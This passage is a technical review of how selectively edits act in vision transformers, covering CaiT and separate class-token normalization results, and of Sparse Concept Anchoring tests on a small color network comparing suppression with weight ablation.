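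Ma and colleagues didn't measure how selective edits are, but a complete block guarantees one kind of selectivity. If no patch attends to the class token in any layer, the patch vectors can't depend on it, so editing the class token has no effect on a segmentation program that uses only the patches. A cap of 0.1 doesn't guarantee this. Even with a complete block, edits to patches can still affect the class token, and an edit to one concept in the class token can still affect another.

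Ma and colleagues only repaired existing models, because training new ones was too expensive. An older design called CaiT has the same one-way separation built in. Its patches first pass through their layers without a class token. The token is then added and collects information from the patches in two final layers.

Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, trained a CaiT model with DINOv2's method. It scored 84.0% on ImageNet, compared with 85.3% for the usual design. When they gave every head an extra learned key and value, which can serve as a built-in sink, CaiT scored 85.2% and the usual design 85.4%. With this change, CaiT was 0.9 points worse on ADE20K segmentation but 0.8 points better at detecting objects. So a design that protects patches from class-token edits may reduce accuracy only slightly, though these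 experiments included no edits.

### Separate weights for class and patch tokens

Marouani and colleagues mainly studied a milder separation, in which the class token and the patches still attend to each other but pass through different weights. They noticed that LayerNorm already distinguishes the two in existing models. Just before attention, it reduces the average cosine similarity between the class token and the patches to around zero or below, while the patches remain similar to one another.

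LayerNorm can do this with shared weights because different coordinates are large in different kinds of token. Suppose the class token is (4, 0, 4) and a patch is (0, 4, 4). Their cosine similarity is 0.5, all of it due to the third coordinate. If the learned gain multiplies that coordinate by 0.1, the similarity falls to 0.01. (The example ignores LayerNorm's mean subtraction and offset.)

Marouani and colleagues made the distinction explicit by giving the class token its own normalization weights in every layer. In some versions, they also gave it its own query, key and value matrices or its own feed-forward network in the first third of the layers. They trained each version from scratch. The table shows results for a large model. Segmentation and depth scores are each averaged over three datasets.

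| Separate weights | Extra parameters | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.4% | 64.5 | 1.232 |
| Normalization | 0.05% | 85.1% | 65.6 | 1.178 |
| Normalization, early queries, keys and values | 8% | 85.2% | 66.6 | 1.165 |
| Normalization, early feed-forward networks | 22% | 85.1% | 65.2 | 1.189 |

Separate normalization produced about half of the gain in segmentation with almost no extra parameters, but it lowered classification accuracy by 0.3 points. Separate queries, keys and values helped only when normalization was also separate. With shared normalization, they did about as well as the ordinary model. More separation was not always better, as the feed-forward result shows.

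The full method also improved segmentation in models with registers. The gains were smaller and less consistent in a huge model, and a large model trained with labels did not benefit.

Separate normalization could change how an edit behaves. Suppose a researcher adds the same vector to every token, and the gain for its main coordinate is 1 for the class token and 0.1 for patches. Attention then receives ten times as much of the edit from the class token as from each patch. This might confine the edit to global information or make its effects harder to predict. Attention still carries changes between the class token and patches in both directions, so separate normalization doesn't guarantee confinement as a complete block would. Marouani and colleagues measured accuracy, segmentation, depth, object detection and the similarity between tokens, but didn't test edits.

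### Reserving a direction for a concept

Putting information in separate tokens can't separate two concepts inside the same token. Sparse Concept Anchoring is a training method that tries to separate them by reserving a direction for a concept in advance, so that researchers can later remove that concept without damaging others. The blog post *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* summarizes tests of the method from an ICLR 2026 workshop paper. Unlike the transformer designs above, the method's stated aim is selective editing, and the tests measured this directly. But they used a tiny network, which compressed a color's red, green and blue values into four or five numbers and then reconstructed the color.

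The concept was red, and training added these terms to the usual reconstruction loss:

1. *Spread the colors out.* The network scales every internal vector to length one, and a penalty discourages the vectors from clustering.
2. *Anchor the concept.* Another term pulls examples labeled "red" toward the first axis. This took about 83 labeled examples out of 96,064, and the labels were deliberately unreliable.
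3. *Isolate the axis.* In one version, a further term pushes every color away from the red axis. It is strong early in training and weak later, so the axis empties before red settles there. It needs no labels.

The researchers removed red in two ways. *Suppression* subtracts the part of a vector h that lies along the red direction r while the network is running:

h′ = h − (h · r) r

*Weight ablation* permanently sets the weights that write to and read from the red axis to zero.

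If suppression is selective, the damage to a color should depend only on its similarity to red. Based on the geometry, the error should be proportional to the squared cosine similarity, so a color with a similarity of 0.5 should be damaged a quarter as much as red. The table shows R², which measures how well similarity to red predicted the actual errors (1 is perfect).

| Training | Suppression | Weight ablation |
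|---|---|---|
| Anchor only | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Anchor and isolation | 0.98 | 0.98 |

With only an anchor, suppression worked as predicted, but weight ablation also damaged cyan because nothing had stopped the network from using the red axis for other colors. Isolating the axis prevented this damage. Knowing where a concept is can therefore be enough for suppression but not for weight ablation.

The two edits also changed red in different ways. Suppression turned it roughly gray, with a measured average squared error of about 0.28, compared with 0.25 for replacing pure red (1, 0, 0) with gray (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Weight ablation gave an error of about 0.34, close to the 0.33 expected if red becomes an arbitrary other color.

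Normalization explains the difference. Suppression acts after the network has scaled the vector to length one, so the vector becomes shorter. Weight ablation acts before that scaling, which then enlarges the small remainder to length one. Deleting a massive activation in a language model has a similar effect.

How selective these edits are depends on which effects count as off-target. Suppressing red also damaged orange, which the post describes as correct because orange is partly red. A user who wanted to remove only red would call it a side effect. Deciding which related behaviors should change would be much harder for a concept such as deception.

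Sparse Concept Anchoring acts on activations, but it also resembles *gradient routing*, which confines a concept to chosen parts of a network by controlling which training examples update which weights.

The post argues that geometry can limit the method's side effects in advance. The color network supports this, but it has no attention, no special tokens and only one place where the concept can be. In a transformer, a concept removed from one token could return when that token attends to another that still contains it, or it could bypass the edited layer through the residual stream. The post lists both as open questions. Training small transformers with and without an anchor, applying the same edit to each and scoring their final outputs would begin to answer them.
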